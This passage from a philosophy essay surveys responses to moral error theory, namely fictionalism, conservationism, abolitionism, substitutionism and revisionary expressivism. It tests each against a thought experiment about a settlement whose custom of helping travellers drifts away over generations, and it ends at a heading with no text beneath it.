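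Direct evidence is scarce. Morris (2025), in *Morality*, a review of Joyce's 2024 book, describes what he thinks may be the only study of its kind. Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee, in "Nastiness, Morality and Religiosity in 33 nations" (2016), compared how much people emphasised morality in everyday life with how favourably they regarded violence. They found a positive correlation both between individuals and between countries or regions. Eight of the ten countries that emphasised morality least regarded violence less favourably than average, while seven of the ten that emphasised it most regarded violence more favourably than average. Morris adds that the places with the most favourable attitudes to violence correspond closely to those that the 2012 Global Peace Index rated as most violent.

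The pattern among these twenty countries is probably not a fluke. If each had been equally likely to fall on either side of the average, 15 or more would have fitted the pattern only about 2% of the time. That figure is somewhat too low, because it treats the countries as independent, and neighbours often aren't.

It is much harder to infer that morality *causes* approval of violence. Living with violence may instead lead people to think more about right and wrong. Poverty, weak courts or a recent war could also increase both moral concern and approval of violence. For example, people without police protection may have to rely on revenge to stay safe, and may regard it as a duty. The study also compares only places where people stress morality more or less, not societies with and without it, so it can't show what would happen if moral thinking disappeared.

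Morris also argues that every large-scale war has needed moral arguments, and that morality is therefore responsible for the deaths of perhaps a billion people in war. This inference is too quick, because wars on that scale also need food and roads, and that doesn't make farming responsible for the deaths. To know morality's net effect on war deaths, we would have to know how many wars people would have fought over land, money or fear without it, and how many it prevented. His political examples are more persuasive. Appeals to individual rights have obstructed gun control and vaccination in the United States, and though moral arguments helped to end slavery, its defenders used them too. Morris claims only that morality's defenders can't assume it does more good than harm, not that he has proved the reverse.

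Ian Hinckfuss made a fuller case in *The Moral Society* (1987). He was an error theorist who thought people would get more of what they want if they gave up moral belief. In his view, a society that believes in moral obligation tends to produce an elite whom everybody regards as morally better. The elite's supposed merit helps justify its wealth and authority, and people at the bottom learn to feel guilty and accept their position as deserved. He also thought morality makes quarrels harder to settle. Two neighbours who both want a well can agree to share it, but if each is convinced he has a *right* to it, each may see compromise as giving in to wickedness.

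Mackie's own theory gives some support to Hinckfuss's objection. The soldiers' sense of honour helps them because it makes them refuse to give way, and the same refusal would make the two neighbours fight over the well. But Hinckfuss has to show that people would manage without moral belief, and the prisoner's dilemma is a reason to doubt it. If Tom and Dan stop believing in honour and think clearly about what each of them wants, they both run. Hinckfuss could answer that friendship or fear of a court martial would keep them at their posts. Perhaps it would, but friendship is a form of sympathy, which Mackie thinks is limited, and a court martial needs judges who do their duty when nobody is watching them.

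Isserow discusses similar arguments from conflict and from history. She looks for other causes of the historical evils that critics blame on morality, and considers how to reduce the misuse of morality without giving it up.

Joyce, who recommends keeping morality as a useful fiction, accepts that ordinary morality has harmful parts. As Morris reports, he replies that he is asking what a population of *error theorists* should do with morality, not how it has affected people past or present. Informed error theorists would adopt only the parts of morality that had proved beneficial. Morris objects that we don't live among error theorists. Most people sincerely believe in their morality, including its destructive parts, and an error theorist who plays along with them may reinforce those parts.

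Morris's objection is strong in the case of value drift, because the people whose values are drifting are mostly believers too. Nobody in the settlement sorted the founders' morality into useful and harmful parts before passing it on. Suppose the founders' children had learned both a duty to help travellers and a belief that the oldest families deserved the best land. Selection would not have kept the first belief for being useful or removed the second for being unfair. If the second had faded, the oldest families would have lost a custom they relied on, and everyone else would have had a better chance at the land.

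## Moral fictionalism and changing values

Joyce offers his advice to error theorists as a solution to the now-what problem. *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory* (Lutz 2014) introduces this problem with the story of Errol, who has just finished a dissertation defending error theory. Errol finds his friend Rachel watching a news report about a serial killer. She says how awful it is and asks whether he agrees. He is about to say yes when he remembers that, on his theory, nothing is awful in the sense she means.

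Lutz treats what Errol should do as a practical question, to be answered by what best serves goals that nearly everyone has, such as holding true beliefs and getting along with friends. Joyce similarly asks how people with broadly shared interests might best carry on after they stop believing in morality. The answer therefore depends on what people want. In *What Should Fictionalists Say About…?*, Ingram notes that it may vary with error theorists' temperaments, desires and place in history. What people in the settlement want changes over the generations, so advice that suits the founders may serve generation 455 badly.

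### A description and a proposal

Philosophers use the word "fictionalism" for two different views. In *Moral Fictionalism* (2005), Mark Kalderon argues that moral talk already works like fiction, and that people who sincerely call cruelty wrong don't believe that it has the property of wrongness. This description of moral talk is usually called "hermeneutic" fictionalism. Joyce thinks that people do believe such things, and he proposes that those who discover that these beliefs are mistaken should go on thinking and talking in moral terms without them. His proposal is usually called "revolutionary" fictionalism.

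In *Precis of moral fictionalism*, Kalderon points out that expressivists usually combine three claims: that a moral judgment is an attitude more like desire than belief, that moral sentences express this attitude, and that the sentences therefore have no moral subject matter. Someone could accept that moral judgments aren't beliefs and still think that "slavery is wrong" means what the error theorist takes it to mean. On this view, a speaker utters the sentence without asserting it, like an actor speaking a line.

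In the state of mind Kalderon describes in *Attitude, Affect, and Authority*, some features of a situation stand out and seem to be reasons, while others fade or seem overruled. For example, a founder who comes across an injured traveller sees the broken leg as a reason to stop, and hardly thinks about being late for market. If this was all that went on in the founders' minds, none of them ever held a false moral belief. The earlier count of 990 mistaken helpers would fall to zero, and the drift would only have replaced one pattern of attention with another.

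The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *error theory and fictionalism* reports the objection that this view implausibly separates what moral sentences mean from how people use them. People who say that slavery is wrong certainly seem to be asserting it.

The revolutionary proposal avoids this objection because it grants that people now believe what they say. *Moral Fictionalism versus the rest* (Restall, Nolan and West 2005) defends fictionalism as a way to save the familiar features of moral practice while agreeing that moral words describe no objective demands. *Moral fictionalism* (Nolan 2012) mentions settling conflicts peacefully and resisting harmful temptations among the possible benefits. Whether people can get these benefits without moral belief depends on the psychology involved, which Joyce has worked out in the most detail.

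### How Joyce's proposal works

An error theorist who follows Joyce's advice keeps her disbelief but stops attending to it. Ingram reports that Joyce compares her to a cinemagoer who still believes that he is in a large room full of strangers but is too absorbed in the film to think about it. She lets moral thinking influence what she does. In *Moral Fictionalism*, a 2011 article with the same title as Kalderon's book, Joyce says that the error theorist habitually applies moral concepts to practical problems and lets herself feel guilt, anger and disgust. Most of the time she speaks, acts and even thinks as if she believed in morality, but if someone presses her seriously, she will concede that it is all false. Because she remains ready to do so, Joyce says that she accepts morality without believing it.

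Joyce argues that something a person disbelieves can still affect her behaviour, odd as that may seem. Stories about people who never existed change our moods and motives, and advertisers know that a catchy jingle can persuade us to spend money.

According to Morris, Joyce claims that his fiction is useful because it ends deliberation, signals allegiance to a society's values and prevents weakness of will. Suppose a member of the settlement is hurrying home in the rain when she sees an injured traveller. If she starts to calculate whether stopping is worth the trouble, she may find an excuse not to. The thought that it would be *wrong* to walk past settles the matter. If she says this aloud, her companions learn that she shares their values. And if she would, on reflection, want to stop but also wants to get out of the rain, the thought may be enough to make her stop.

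Herbert (2024), in *Moral Fictionalism vs Moral Abolitionism*, recounts one of Joyce's everyday examples, which is about exercise. Joyce wants to get fit and knows that about fifty sit-ups a day would do, sometimes more and sometimes fewer. But he does better if he tells himself that he *must* do fifty. The rule isn't strictly true, but it stops him from bargaining with himself every evening. Joyce (2024) generalises the point in *Yes to moral fictionalism; no to religious fictionalism*. People sometimes have to approach their goals indirectly, and he thinks they can pursue their non-moral goals better by treating them as if they were categorical duties, under a "Kantian moral veneer".

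Whether a fictionalist lies when she makes a moral claim depends on her audience. Joyce imagines David, an error theorist among believers, who says that punching babies is morally wrong. David detests baby-punching for non-moral reasons, but his listeners will think he believes in moral wrongness, so he is lying. Joyce considers this a harmless lie that saves a long and confusing explanation. If everybody were an error theorist and understood moral talk as make-believe, nobody would take such remarks as expressions of belief, so making them would not be lying.

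### Two answers about the drift

Suppose everyone in the settlement is an error theorist, and the founders adopt a fiction in which members have a duty to help strangers and to keep the custom alive. A founder can then say "it would be wrong to let the custom die" much as a reader can say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. Both statements are correct within their fictions. If someone seriously asks her whether it would be wrong, she will say no and explain that she keeps the fiction because it helps her get what she wants.

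The two answers can conflict when circumstances change. If the neighbouring town opens its hospital, she may decide that the duty to stop for travellers is no longer worth the trouble and remove it from the fiction. Abandoning that duty was forbidden within the original fiction, but she can't use the fiction to decide whether to keep it. She has to ask what she wants, and the only losses she can find that way are ones an error theorist could already acknowledge. Fictionalism lets her describe the drift more forcefully, but it doesn't add to those losses.

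Lutz complains that fictionalism trivialises people's deepest convictions. Errol would never commit murder, and this commitment is central to how he sees himself, yet the fictionalist advises him to treat it like "once upon a time there lived a dragon". A founder who has devoted her life to helping travellers might feel equally insulted. Joyce can reply that the advice applies only to her moral judgment. Her horror at the thought of a man dying by the road is real, and the fiction is meant to help her act on it.

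### Temptation

The fiction is useful only if it motivates people even when they would rather do something else. Morris finds a possible inconsistency here in Joyce's 2024 book. Joyce wants the fictionalist's principles to have a "no-questions-asked finality", because a principle that invites questions can't end deliberation. But he also wants her to know that their justification is practical and that she can adjust them when they stop being useful. Morris suspects that this knowledge would weaken their influence on her, and perhaps remove it.

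Joyce could answer that the fictionalist doesn't reconsider a principle every time it is inconvenient. She can review her principles at home on a quiet evening and follow them without question on the road. But temptation gives people a motive to review their principles early. Someone who is cold, late and half a mile from home may start to question whether the duty to stop is still worth having.

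Herbert raises a similar worry. Simon finds a purse full of cash and an elderly woman's identity card in a street without cameras. If his only reason for returning it is that stealing is wrong, he will probably remember that he doesn't believe this. Herbert compares the case to that of an atheist, whom fear of God doesn't keep from stealing. He also compares it to parents using Father Christmas to make a child behave, which works only while the child believes in him and would hardly work on the other parent.

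She doesn't think the sit-ups example helps Joyce's case. The rule of doing fifty sit-ups a day serves an end he already has, whereas morality is supposed to stop people from doing things that are in their interest. She predicts that on a tired evening he will remember that he doesn't really need to do fifty and will stop at twenty. The rule also has some truth behind it, since fifty sit-ups a day would make him fit, but error theorists think there is no truth in the claim that stealing is wrong.

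Joyce's best reply is that this ignores the weighty non-moral considerations behind the "moral overlay". Simon can think about what losing the money would mean to its owner, or imagine his grandmother in her place. Moral language, Joyce says, "focuses attention in a way that straight talk cannot". Herbert regards this as an admission of defeat. Joyce had promised that moral thoughts would strengthen Simon's motivation, but if sympathy would make Simon return the purse, he doesn't need the fiction.

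But a fiction can strengthen a motive without supplying one, just as an alarm clock helps people who already have a reason to get up. Joyce also claims less than Herbert's test requires. In his 2011 article he says that, if all goes well, the fiction won't encourage a person to do anything she wouldn't choose on reflection for non-moral reasons. The fiction also doesn't have to work every time. If someone would do his sit-ups on 200 days a year without the rule and does them on 250 days with it, the rule has helped, even though he still ignores it on 115 days.

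Whether a moral fiction would help as much is an empirical question, but Ingram gives a reason to doubt it. Joyce compares the fictionalist to Janet, whose ultimate aim is happiness but who does better by forgetting about happiness and treating stamp collecting as valuable for its own sake. Joyce sees no reason to think she would drop this pretence lightly, since it serves her well and she knows it. Ingram points out that stamp collecting takes Janet's mind off happiness because stamps have little to do with it. He compares the fictionalist instead to someone who collects hats to forget that he is going bald, because moral thoughts are so close to the question of whether morality is true that they may remind an error theorist of her view that it isn't.

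Lutz adds that if the fiction works, it works by self-deception. A theatregoer who runs on stage to save the princess has mistaken a play for real life. Someone who refrains from stealing only because of the fiction that stealing is wrong is also acting on something she is supposed to be only pretending to believe. Lutz allows that the benefits might be worth some self-deception. Joyce would deny that it is deception, since the person pretending has only turned her attention away from the truth and will admit it if asked.

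Even a fiction that worked perfectly against temptation wouldn't stop the drift in the settlement, where helpers never give in to temptation but leave fewer successors. To slow the decline, the members would have to use the fiction to recruit people as well as to strengthen their own resolve. Suppose that in each generation it wins over a fraction c of the children who would otherwise have become non-helpers. If the odds of helpers to non-helpers are r in one generation, then in the next they are

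(0.98r + c) ÷ (1 − c)

and they stop changing when r = c ÷ (0.02 − c). If the fiction wins over 1 in 100 of these children, the share of helpers falls towards a half and stays there. If it wins over just under 2 in 100, the share remains at 99%. This assumes that recruiting is as easy when helpers are rare as when they are common, which is generous. Still, a story that attracted a few children who weren't going to be helpers would do more for the custom than one that made every existing helper more resolute.

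### One generation's commitment and the next generation's interests

The sit-ups work as a form of precommitment because the man wants to be fit both when he makes the rule and when he has to follow it. On a lazy evening he may want other things more, but the rule protects an interest he still has. The founders and their successors may not share such an interest. If a member of generation 455 doesn't care about travellers, the duty to help them doesn't protect any long-term interest of his from a passing temptation, and the fiction may do nothing for him except get his clothes wet when he helps.

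A founder can pass the fiction on to a daughter who shares her concern for travellers, because that concern gives the daughter her own reason to keep it. Nearly all the children in the early generations share the concern. But a child who doesn't care about travellers gains nothing by accepting the duty, except perhaps her neighbours' good opinion, and the fiction gives her no reason to start caring.

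The founders also cannot make the fiction binding. Parfit's young Russian gave his wife the power to hold him to his intentions, but a fictionalist keeps that power herself, because she can still step back, admit that the duty isn't real and ask whether to go on with it. If the founders raised their descendants never to do this, they would be raising them to believe that the duty is real.

The founders' upbringing may make the fiction look more durable than it is. In *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce describes someone who learns to think in terms of right and wrong as a child, later becomes an error theorist, and happily keeps thinking that way because the habit is so deep. The founders may be in this position, but their great-grandchildren might have heard about duty only from people who would admit, if asked, that there is no such thing. Make-believe may have less influence on people who never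 held the belief than on people who once did.

The signalling benefit may even speed up the drift. A founder who talks of a duty to strangers shows that she shares her neighbours' values, but once 99% of her neighbours ignore strangers, the same talk marks her as eccentric. Anyone who keeps a moral fiction partly to show allegiance to the values around her therefore has a reason to change it when those values change.

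### A rival fiction that serves people equally well

Suppose generation 455 has a moral fiction of its own, in which members must keep promises, share the harvest and never burden their neighbours with the troubles of outsiders. The fiction ends their deliberations, shows who is loyal and protects them from weakness of will. It serves them as well as the founders' fiction served the founders. If the last few helpers are fictionalists, they may want to object.

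People who accept the old moral fiction can say that it is wrong to leave a man lying in the road, and within that fiction they are right. Within the new fiction, it is right to walk past him. Neither side can appeal to a moral truth outside the fictions, just as readers of one novel can't refute another novel by quoting from their own. Those who accept the old fiction can still say that the new one is terrible for travellers and that they hate it. But they would then be reporting a personal loss and a loss by their own standards, which they could do without any fiction.

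The helpers could say more against the new fiction if it served its users badly. In the large settlement where most members are strangers, for instance, a helper could point out that even the non-helpers would gain if people stopped for the injured. That would be practical advice, and it would give no reason to change to people whose own fiction served them just as well.

Familiarity gives the founders' fiction only a temporary advantage. Restall and his co-authors suggested that a fiction close to people's current morality would be easier to institute than one constructed from nothing. That is a reason to keep the duty to strangers while most members help them, but once members have ignored strangers for a few thousand years, it becomes a reason to leave the duty out.

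### Obligations that a useful fiction would omit

Gerritsen argues in *The Second Revolution of Moral Fictionalism* that adopting fictionalism would change the content of morality as well as people's attitude to it. On Joyce's view, error theorists have a reason to keep a moral fiction only if it serves their preferences. The same test must determine *which* fiction they keep. The morality they already had is very unlikely to have been the most useful one available, so they should revise it.

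To predict the result, Gerritsen turns to David Gauthier, who argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that morality consists of constraints that rational people would accept for their own benefit. Gauthier wasn't an error theorist, but like Joyce, he appeals to no moral premises, holds that people's reasons depend on their preferences, and recommends morality because cooperation benefits those who take part. In Gauthier's version, each person is better off if others restrain themselves, and others will do so only towards people who restrain themselves in return.

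This gives nobody a reason to restrain herself towards those who can offer her nothing. Gauthier accepted that his theory therefore omits many familiar obligations. It includes no duties to societies we don't cooperate with, to animals, to people whose disabilities prevent them from cooperating on equal terms, or to future people whose lives don't overlap with ours.

Gerritsen concludes that the most useful fiction would omit obligations to outsiders, animals and future people, and would make obligations to severely disabled people depend on how much others happen to care about them. Fictionalists would not think about future people in moral terms, just as they don't think in moral terms about whether to go for a run. She isn't suggesting that they should pretend it is permissible to ruin future people's lives.

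Distant descendants are clearly among the people she has in mind. Her argument seems to extend to the preservation of values, though that isn't its subject. Travellers who never return can't repay the settlement, so a duty to help them would be hard to justify in this way even in generation 0. A duty to preserve the custom for travellers 11,000 years later would be even harder to justify, since nobody alive then can do anything for the founders. Gauthier hoped to connect all generations through the overlap between each one and the next, but Gerritsen cites work by Arrhenius that finds his assumptions highly implausible. A founder may treat her children well so that they will look after her in old age, but that bargain is complete when she dies and doesn't depend on what happens in generation 455.

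One objection is that people couldn't revise their morality so freely. Gerritsen replies that they would only have to drop burdensome obligations, not learn to feel new ones, and that they could do this gradually and raise later generations on the reduced version. If so, adopting fictionalism itself causes value drift. But she may underestimate the harm. Stopping for anyone who is hurt may be an easier habit to keep than first checking whether he lives locally, and people who trained themselves to ignore injured travellers might become worse at helping members of their own settlement.

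Some error theorists will not mind that their fiction is unconventional. But Joyce originally recommended fictionalism partly because it would let life go on much as before. Gerritsen's argument casts doubt on that benefit, even if fictionalism remains the best policy for error theorists.

A more promising reply is that people care about others. Gauthier set such preferences aside, but Joyce can count them, and a fiction that leads people to help travellers is useful to anyone who wants travellers helped. Gerritsen answers that sympathy is strongest towards people who are nearby, familiar and in visible need. Many people now help distant strangers because they believe they ought to, and fictionalists would have lost that belief. This is plausible in general, but the founders are an exception. In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 wanted travellers to get help in the distant future, whatever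 the people alive then might want. Those founders have good reason to include the duty in their fiction. But whether it stays there depends on how many members care about travellers, and by generation 228 the helpers are a minority. The other members could then drop the duty because of the drift that the founders hoped it would prevent.

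## Conservationism, abolitionism and replacing moral beliefs

A fictionalist can drop a duty that no longer serves her, partly because she never believed in it. Jonas Olson's proposal, conservationism, advises error theorists to keep their moral beliefs. On this view, a founder who becomes convinced that no moral claim is true should still believe in everyday life that it is wrong to leave a traveller by the road. The name refers to keeping moral beliefs, whether traditional or not.

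Conservationists think we should keep our moral beliefs even after concluding that they are false. Jaquet (2020), in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*, compares moral beliefs with beliefs about arithmetic and about God. If we discovered that all arithmetical beliefs are false because they presuppose facts that don't exist, we would still do well to believe that 1 + 1 = 2, since giving it up would have terrible consequences. Atheists, on the other hand, rarely go on believing that God disapproves of things. Conservationists think moral beliefs are more like beliefs about sums than like beliefs about God.

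### How the compartments are meant to work

Olson recommends keeping the two views in separate compartments, as Lutz explains in *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*. On the road, the founder believes that walking past would be wrong, but in a seminar room, or wherever else she examines morality critically, she attends to her belief that nothing is wrong. Olson distinguishes occurrent beliefs, which a person has in mind, from dispositional beliefs, which a person holds without thinking about them, as most people believe that whales are mammals while cooking dinner. On the road, her moral belief is occurrent and her belief that nothing is wrong is only dispositional.

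Olson thinks people hold contradictory beliefs all the time. A man may know that a politician is a notorious liar, yet find himself believing her during a speech because she speaks so well. Lutz thinks this misdescribes the case. If the speech convinces the man, he no longer disbelieves her, and he changes his mind back when the effect wears off. Believing something plausibly involves being ready to rely on it in deciding what to do, and nobody can be ready to rely on both a claim and its denial. If the man is torn between believing and disbelieving her, he has suspended judgment.

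A conservationist could accept this and advise the error theorist to change her mind whenever it is useful, believing in the duty on the road and disbelieving in it in the seminar. Lutz calls that fickle. If she holds both beliefs at once, he thinks she is irrational, because a dispositional belief is still a full belief, and the two beliefs contradict each other even if she keeps them in separate compartments. He compares the policy to Orwell's doublethink. But these problems matter only to someone who wants to be consistent and avoid false beliefs. Most people want this to some extent, but a founder may care about it less than she cares about travellers.

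*Which answers to the now what question collapse into abolitionism (if any)?* (Kalf, 2023) describes Joyce's worry that accepting false moral beliefs loosens a person's standards and leads her to accept many other false beliefs, until she becomes what Joyce calls an "epistemic wreck". A founder who believes in the duty because it is useful might also come to believe that a bridge is sound because she needs to cross it. The compartments are meant to prevent this, but whether they would do so for a lifetime is an empirical question.

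Olson thinks fictionalism is less stable than conservationism. In *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists*, Svoboda (2015) reports Olson's point that fictionalists try to avoid moral belief while encouraging ways of thinking that tend to produce it. If a fictionalist comes to believe that stealing is wrong and so resists the temptation to steal, she has failed by her own standards, even though the belief helped her. A conservationist doesn't have to guard against such beliefs.

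The two policies may be closer than this suggests. Joyce's definitions, as Jaquet sets them out, imply that anyone who assents to a claim in everyday life but rejects it when thinking most critically is only making believe. Olson's conservationist rejects moral claims in the seminar room, so she is a fictionalist by these definitions. The dispute is partly about what to call her state of mind, though Olson and Joyce would still disagree about whether she should worry when the pretence turns into conviction.

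Svoboda doubts that a moral belief would motivate someone who thinks it is false. Olson answers that the motivation comes from the person's likes and dislikes. A founder who believes that it is wrong to leave a traveller presumably also hates the idea. When she is cold and late, she may stop feeling that dislike, and the thought that walking past is wrong can remind her of it. Svoboda replies that this makes the moral belief superfluous. People do lose sight of what they care about when they are tired, but it is unclear why a false belief would remind them better than a true one, such as the belief that they will be ashamed tomorrow.

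Moral beliefs may be more useful in conversation. Olson suggests that saying "murder is wrong" conveys the command not to murder, even if the sentence is false. Believers can also disagree in a way that some fictionalists can't. He imagines a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, arguing with a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong even if they have the best outcome. If each only reports what is true in a favourite moral fiction, both can be right. If they believe what they say, they contradict each other, though an error theorist will think both are mistaken.

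### Conservationists on both sides of the drift

In daily life, a conservationist founder sincerely believes that the drift is a moral loss. This belief gives her a motive to resist it, and she may make sacrifices that a fictionalist would reconsider. She can also teach her children to believe in the duty, so that her great-grandchildren grow up with a conviction rather than a pretence. If error theory is correct, her belief is still untrue, so conservationism doesn't turn the drift into a moral loss.

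A conservationist founder's motive may fail her when she plans furthest ahead. If the founders want to bind people who will live 11,000 years later, they have to ask why their values should outlast them, and why those people's wishes shouldn't count for more. Asking this is close to what a conservationist does in the seminar room, where she attends to her belief that no outcome is morally better than another. She can easily set error theory aside when she stops for a man with a broken leg, but she may not be able to when she is drafting a charter.

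The justification for conservationism also applies to people with other values. Olson recommends keeping moral beliefs because they are useful to the people who hold them. In one version of the settlement, the later members believe they have a moral right to walk past. If a member of generation 455 becomes an error theorist, a conservationist will advise him to keep this belief in daily life, and he will then sincerely regard the drift as a moral gain. Likewise, if the settlement first accepts error theory in generation 300, when 18.8% of members help, its conservationists will preserve a morality that most members take to permit walking past.

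Olson's account of motivation creates a further difficulty for the founders. Suppose they pass on the belief in the duty but not the concern for travellers. A descendant then believes that it is wrong to walk past but doesn't mind doing it. On Olson's account, the belief motivates her by reminding her of a dislike, which she lacks, so she may do what she believes to be wrong without much struggle.

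Conservationism might at least stop moral belief from disappearing, depending on why it is disappearing. Suppose everyone in the settlement accepts error theory in generation 100, when 92.9% still help, and half the helpers stop because they no longer believe in the duty. The share of helpers immediately falls to about 46.5%, a level that selection alone would not have reached until around generation 234. If selection then continues as before, the share falls to 1% by about generation 320 instead of 455. Conservationism would prevent the sudden fall if the compartments work, but it would not prevent the gradual one. In the version of the settlement where non-helpers have no moral beliefs about strangers, belief in the duty declines because fewer children acquire it, and those who never acquire it have no such belief to conserve.

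So conservationism gives error theorists a reason to keep moral beliefs, but little reason to keep one set of them rather than replace it with another. Olson and Björn Eriksson have since added to conservationism, and call the result negotiationism. They think conservationism is more promising than fictionalism or abolitionism but leaves some questions open. They also think that what error theorists should do with moral thought depends largely on their context, and admit that this answer is untidy.

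The context changes as values drift. In generation 0, an error theorist lives among people who believe in the duty to help travellers, and she can appeal to it whenever she needs their cooperation. By generation 455, hardly anyone accepts that duty, so an error theorist will seldom achieve anything by appealing to it. If error theorists adapt their moral practice to the people around them, they will tend to follow the drift. But the founders could also use their context, because while they make up 99% of the settlement, they can easily agree to share the burden of helping.

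### Giving up moral belief while keeping the concern

Abolitionists such as Richard Garner, Ian Hinckfuss and Joel Marks think that error theorists should stop making moral judgments, just as chemists stopped making claims about phlogiston. In *After Moral Error Theory, After Moral Realism*, Ingram (2015) sees the view as essentially a ban on ascribing moral properties to acts, in speech or thought. People could still use words like "ought" and "good" to talk about what is in someone's interests. Parents could use rewards and penalties to train their children to pursue long-term interests instead of giving in to temptation.

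Ingram bases his case mainly on Hinckfuss's argument that moral conviction makes people unwilling to compromise. Ingram suggests this is partly why the US Congress deadlocks over budgets, since many members regard their views on government spending as morally authoritative. He is more sceptical than Hinckfuss and Garner about how much morality contributes to war, and he admits the whole discussion is speculative.

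In the settlement, founders who believe in an unconditional duty to stop for travellers might refuse to excuse anyone from it. Founders who only want travellers to get help could let reluctant members pay the helpers instead. If the payments covered the cost of helping, the drift would stop. Abolitionists could therefore do more than moralists to preserve the custom, although reluctant members would need some motive to accept the bargain.

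Lutz argues that abolitionism has serious drawbacks. Moral thinking is so central to people's characters that they may be unable to give it up. If they do, they lose a psychological check on acts they would later regret. Their conversations also become awkward, because someone who answers "Isn't that awful?" with "I hate serial killers" sounds evasive. Kalf cites William Lycan's view that people would need a steady diet of hard drugs, or something equally powerful, to free themselves from moral intuitions. Garner thinks cutting back on moral talk is easier than that.

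An abolitionist founder may be glad that fewer people in the settlement believe in a duty to help, but hate that the desire to help is disappearing too. Marks, whose version of abolitionism Dines discusses, proposes making do with desire. A founder who follows Marks can resist the drift because she wants travellers to get help. Ingram's proposal gives her less reason to resist if she interprets it narrowly, because a splint given to somebody in generation 455 does nothing for her own well-being. She has to count her concern for travellers among her interests.

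Ingram adds that moral realists could be abolitionists too. If there are moral properties, they will still exist after people stop mentioning them, and a realist who thinks that moral talk does more harm than good may prefer to give it up. In a settlement of realist abolitionists, the drift could be a moral loss even if nobody called it one. Whether people keep moral talk therefore doesn't determine whether they can suffer a moral loss.

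### Replacing moral beliefs

Lutz proposes that error theorists replace their moral beliefs with true beliefs that can serve many of the same purposes. He calls this substitutionism. To find a replacement, an error theorist identifies what people commit themselves to when they use a moral concept, discards the commitments that nothing in the world satisfies, and keeps the rest as a "salvaged concept". In the version Lutz prefers, a founder stops believing that it is wrong to leave a traveller and believes instead that she disapproves of it. She can still say "it's wrong", but she uses the words to report her disapproval. If desires provide reasons, her disapproval also gives her a reason to stop and help.

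Her neighbours will usually misunderstand her. Lutz argues that this needn't matter. In his example, Steve and Rhonda are on a scavenger hunt for figures with four equal sides. Rhonda can't tell a rhombus from a square, so when Steve sees a rhombus he says "There's a square." He is wrong, but they find what they are looking for. His remark would have misled her if they had been looking for right angles. Similarly, a founder's use of "wrong" does no harm among people who want travellers to get help, but it may mislead a successor who wants to know whether he has a duty to help whatever anyone feels about it.

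The choice of substitute affects what people can say as values drift. Lutz mentions that someone with relativist leanings could replace her moral beliefs with beliefs about the dominant norms of her culture. "It is wrong to leave a traveller" would then be true in generation 0 and false in generation 455. The last few helpers would have to deny that leaving a traveller was wrong, however much they hated it. If they instead used the sentence to report their own disapproval, it would remain true whenever one of them said it.

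Svoboda recommends revisionary expressivism, which replaces moral beliefs with attitudes rather than with beliefs about attitudes. A founder who follows this proposal might say "Hooray for helping travellers!", or keep the ordinary moral sentence and use it to express approval. Her approval can move her to act, and because it is neither true nor false, she makes no error. She can also disagree with a successor who dislikes the custom, the way someone who wants a war to end disagrees with someone who wants it to continue.

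Explaining how the founder can reason is harder. Suppose she thinks it is wrong to leave a traveller, and that if this is wrong, it is also wrong to teach children to do it. The conclusion that it is wrong to teach them seems to follow, but attitudes don't follow from one another as truths do. According to Jaquet, Svoboda borrows a solution from Simon Blackburn. On this account, accepting the "if" sentence means disapproving of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of leaving travellers without disapproving of teaching children to leave them. If the founder accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, she has the combination she disapproves of. Critics say this makes her irrational but doesn't make the argument valid. Svoboda thinks the solution may be enough for practical purposes.

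Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge defend a wider version of expressivism for the case where all practical normative judgments are false, not only moral ones. In that case, the claim that we *should* become expressivists looks false as well. Svoboda explains that they treat it as a claim about function, meaning that expressivism would let normative talk keep serving its function. They then use the new expressivist talk to argue that this function is worth serving. They admit that this is circular but deny that it is viciously circular. A founder could endorse her opposition to the drift in the same way, but so could a successor who supports it.

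For each proposal, the table shows what a founder can say in daily life against the drift, and what a later member who likes the drift can reply.

| Proposal | Founder | Later member |
|---|---|---|
| Conservationism | "It is a moral loss", which she believes | "It is a moral gain", which he believes |
| Abolitionism | "I want travellers to get help" | "I don't" |
| Substitutionism about one's own attitudes | "It is wrong", meaning that she disapproves | "It isn't wrong", meaning that he doesn't disapprove |
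| Substitutionism about cultural norms | "It is wrong", meaning that her society's norms forbid it | "It isn't wrong", meaning that his society's norms allow it |
| Revisionary expressivism | "It is wrong", expressing disapproval | "It isn't wrong", expressing tolerance |

On every proposal, his reply is in as good order as her complaint.

### Whether replacement is only abolition

Jaquet argues that substitutionism and revisionary expressivism are forms of abolitionism. Abolitionists object only to moral judgments, so they can accept any replacement that isn't one. By error theorists' own account, the replacements aren't moral judgments. Error theorists think that a judgment must presuppose a special kind of fact to count as moral, and the replacements are designed to avoid presupposing such facts.

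Substitutionists keep the word "wrong" and abolitionists get rid of it, but Jaquet argues that this difference is only verbal. He imagines an abolitionist who coins the word "rong" to mean exactly what substitutionists now mean by "wrong". It would be odd if a single letter made one word moral and the other not. He also argues that people's attitudes are what motivate them, so an abolitionist with the same attitudes as a substitutionist gets the same benefits. The argument doesn't apply to a fictionalist who makes believe that stealing is wrong, because the claim she entertains is a genuine moral claim, with its false presupposition.

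Kalf replies that abolitionists, who think moralising does harm, can't accept the replacements because most listeners would mistake them for moral judgments. If someone at a staff meeting says that lazy Pete's car has broken down, her colleagues infer that Pete isn't coming. Likewise, ordinary listeners who hear "Hurray! Giving to charity" infer that the speaker thinks giving to charity is morally right. The speaker could add that she isn't talking about morality, but Kalf thinks few people outside philosophy would understand her. On the abolitionists' own view, the replacements would therefore inflame disputes just as moral judgments do.

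This reply makes abolitionism very hard to practise. If listeners hear "Hurray! Giving to charity" as a moral judgment, they will probably hear "I want travellers to get help" as one too, and an abolitionist could then say little about anything that affects other people. Kalf accepts something like this, and suggests that abolitionists could speak freely among themselves or teach other people enough metaethics to understand them. But Garner suggests replacing morality with "motivational aids", which fits Jaquet's reading better. Kalf thinks that Garner means private aids to willpower, and that even this is hard to reconcile with Garner's view that morality usually recommends the wrong things.

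Kalf also grants that his objection loses its force in a society of error theorists, where nobody would mistake a replacement for a moral judgment. So if everyone in the settlement is an error theorist, a substitutionist founder and an abolitionist founder differ only in the words they use to oppose the drift. The words matter more if most members believe in morality, because "it's wrong" may persuade people whom "I don't want it" would not.

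### Dines's objection from loss

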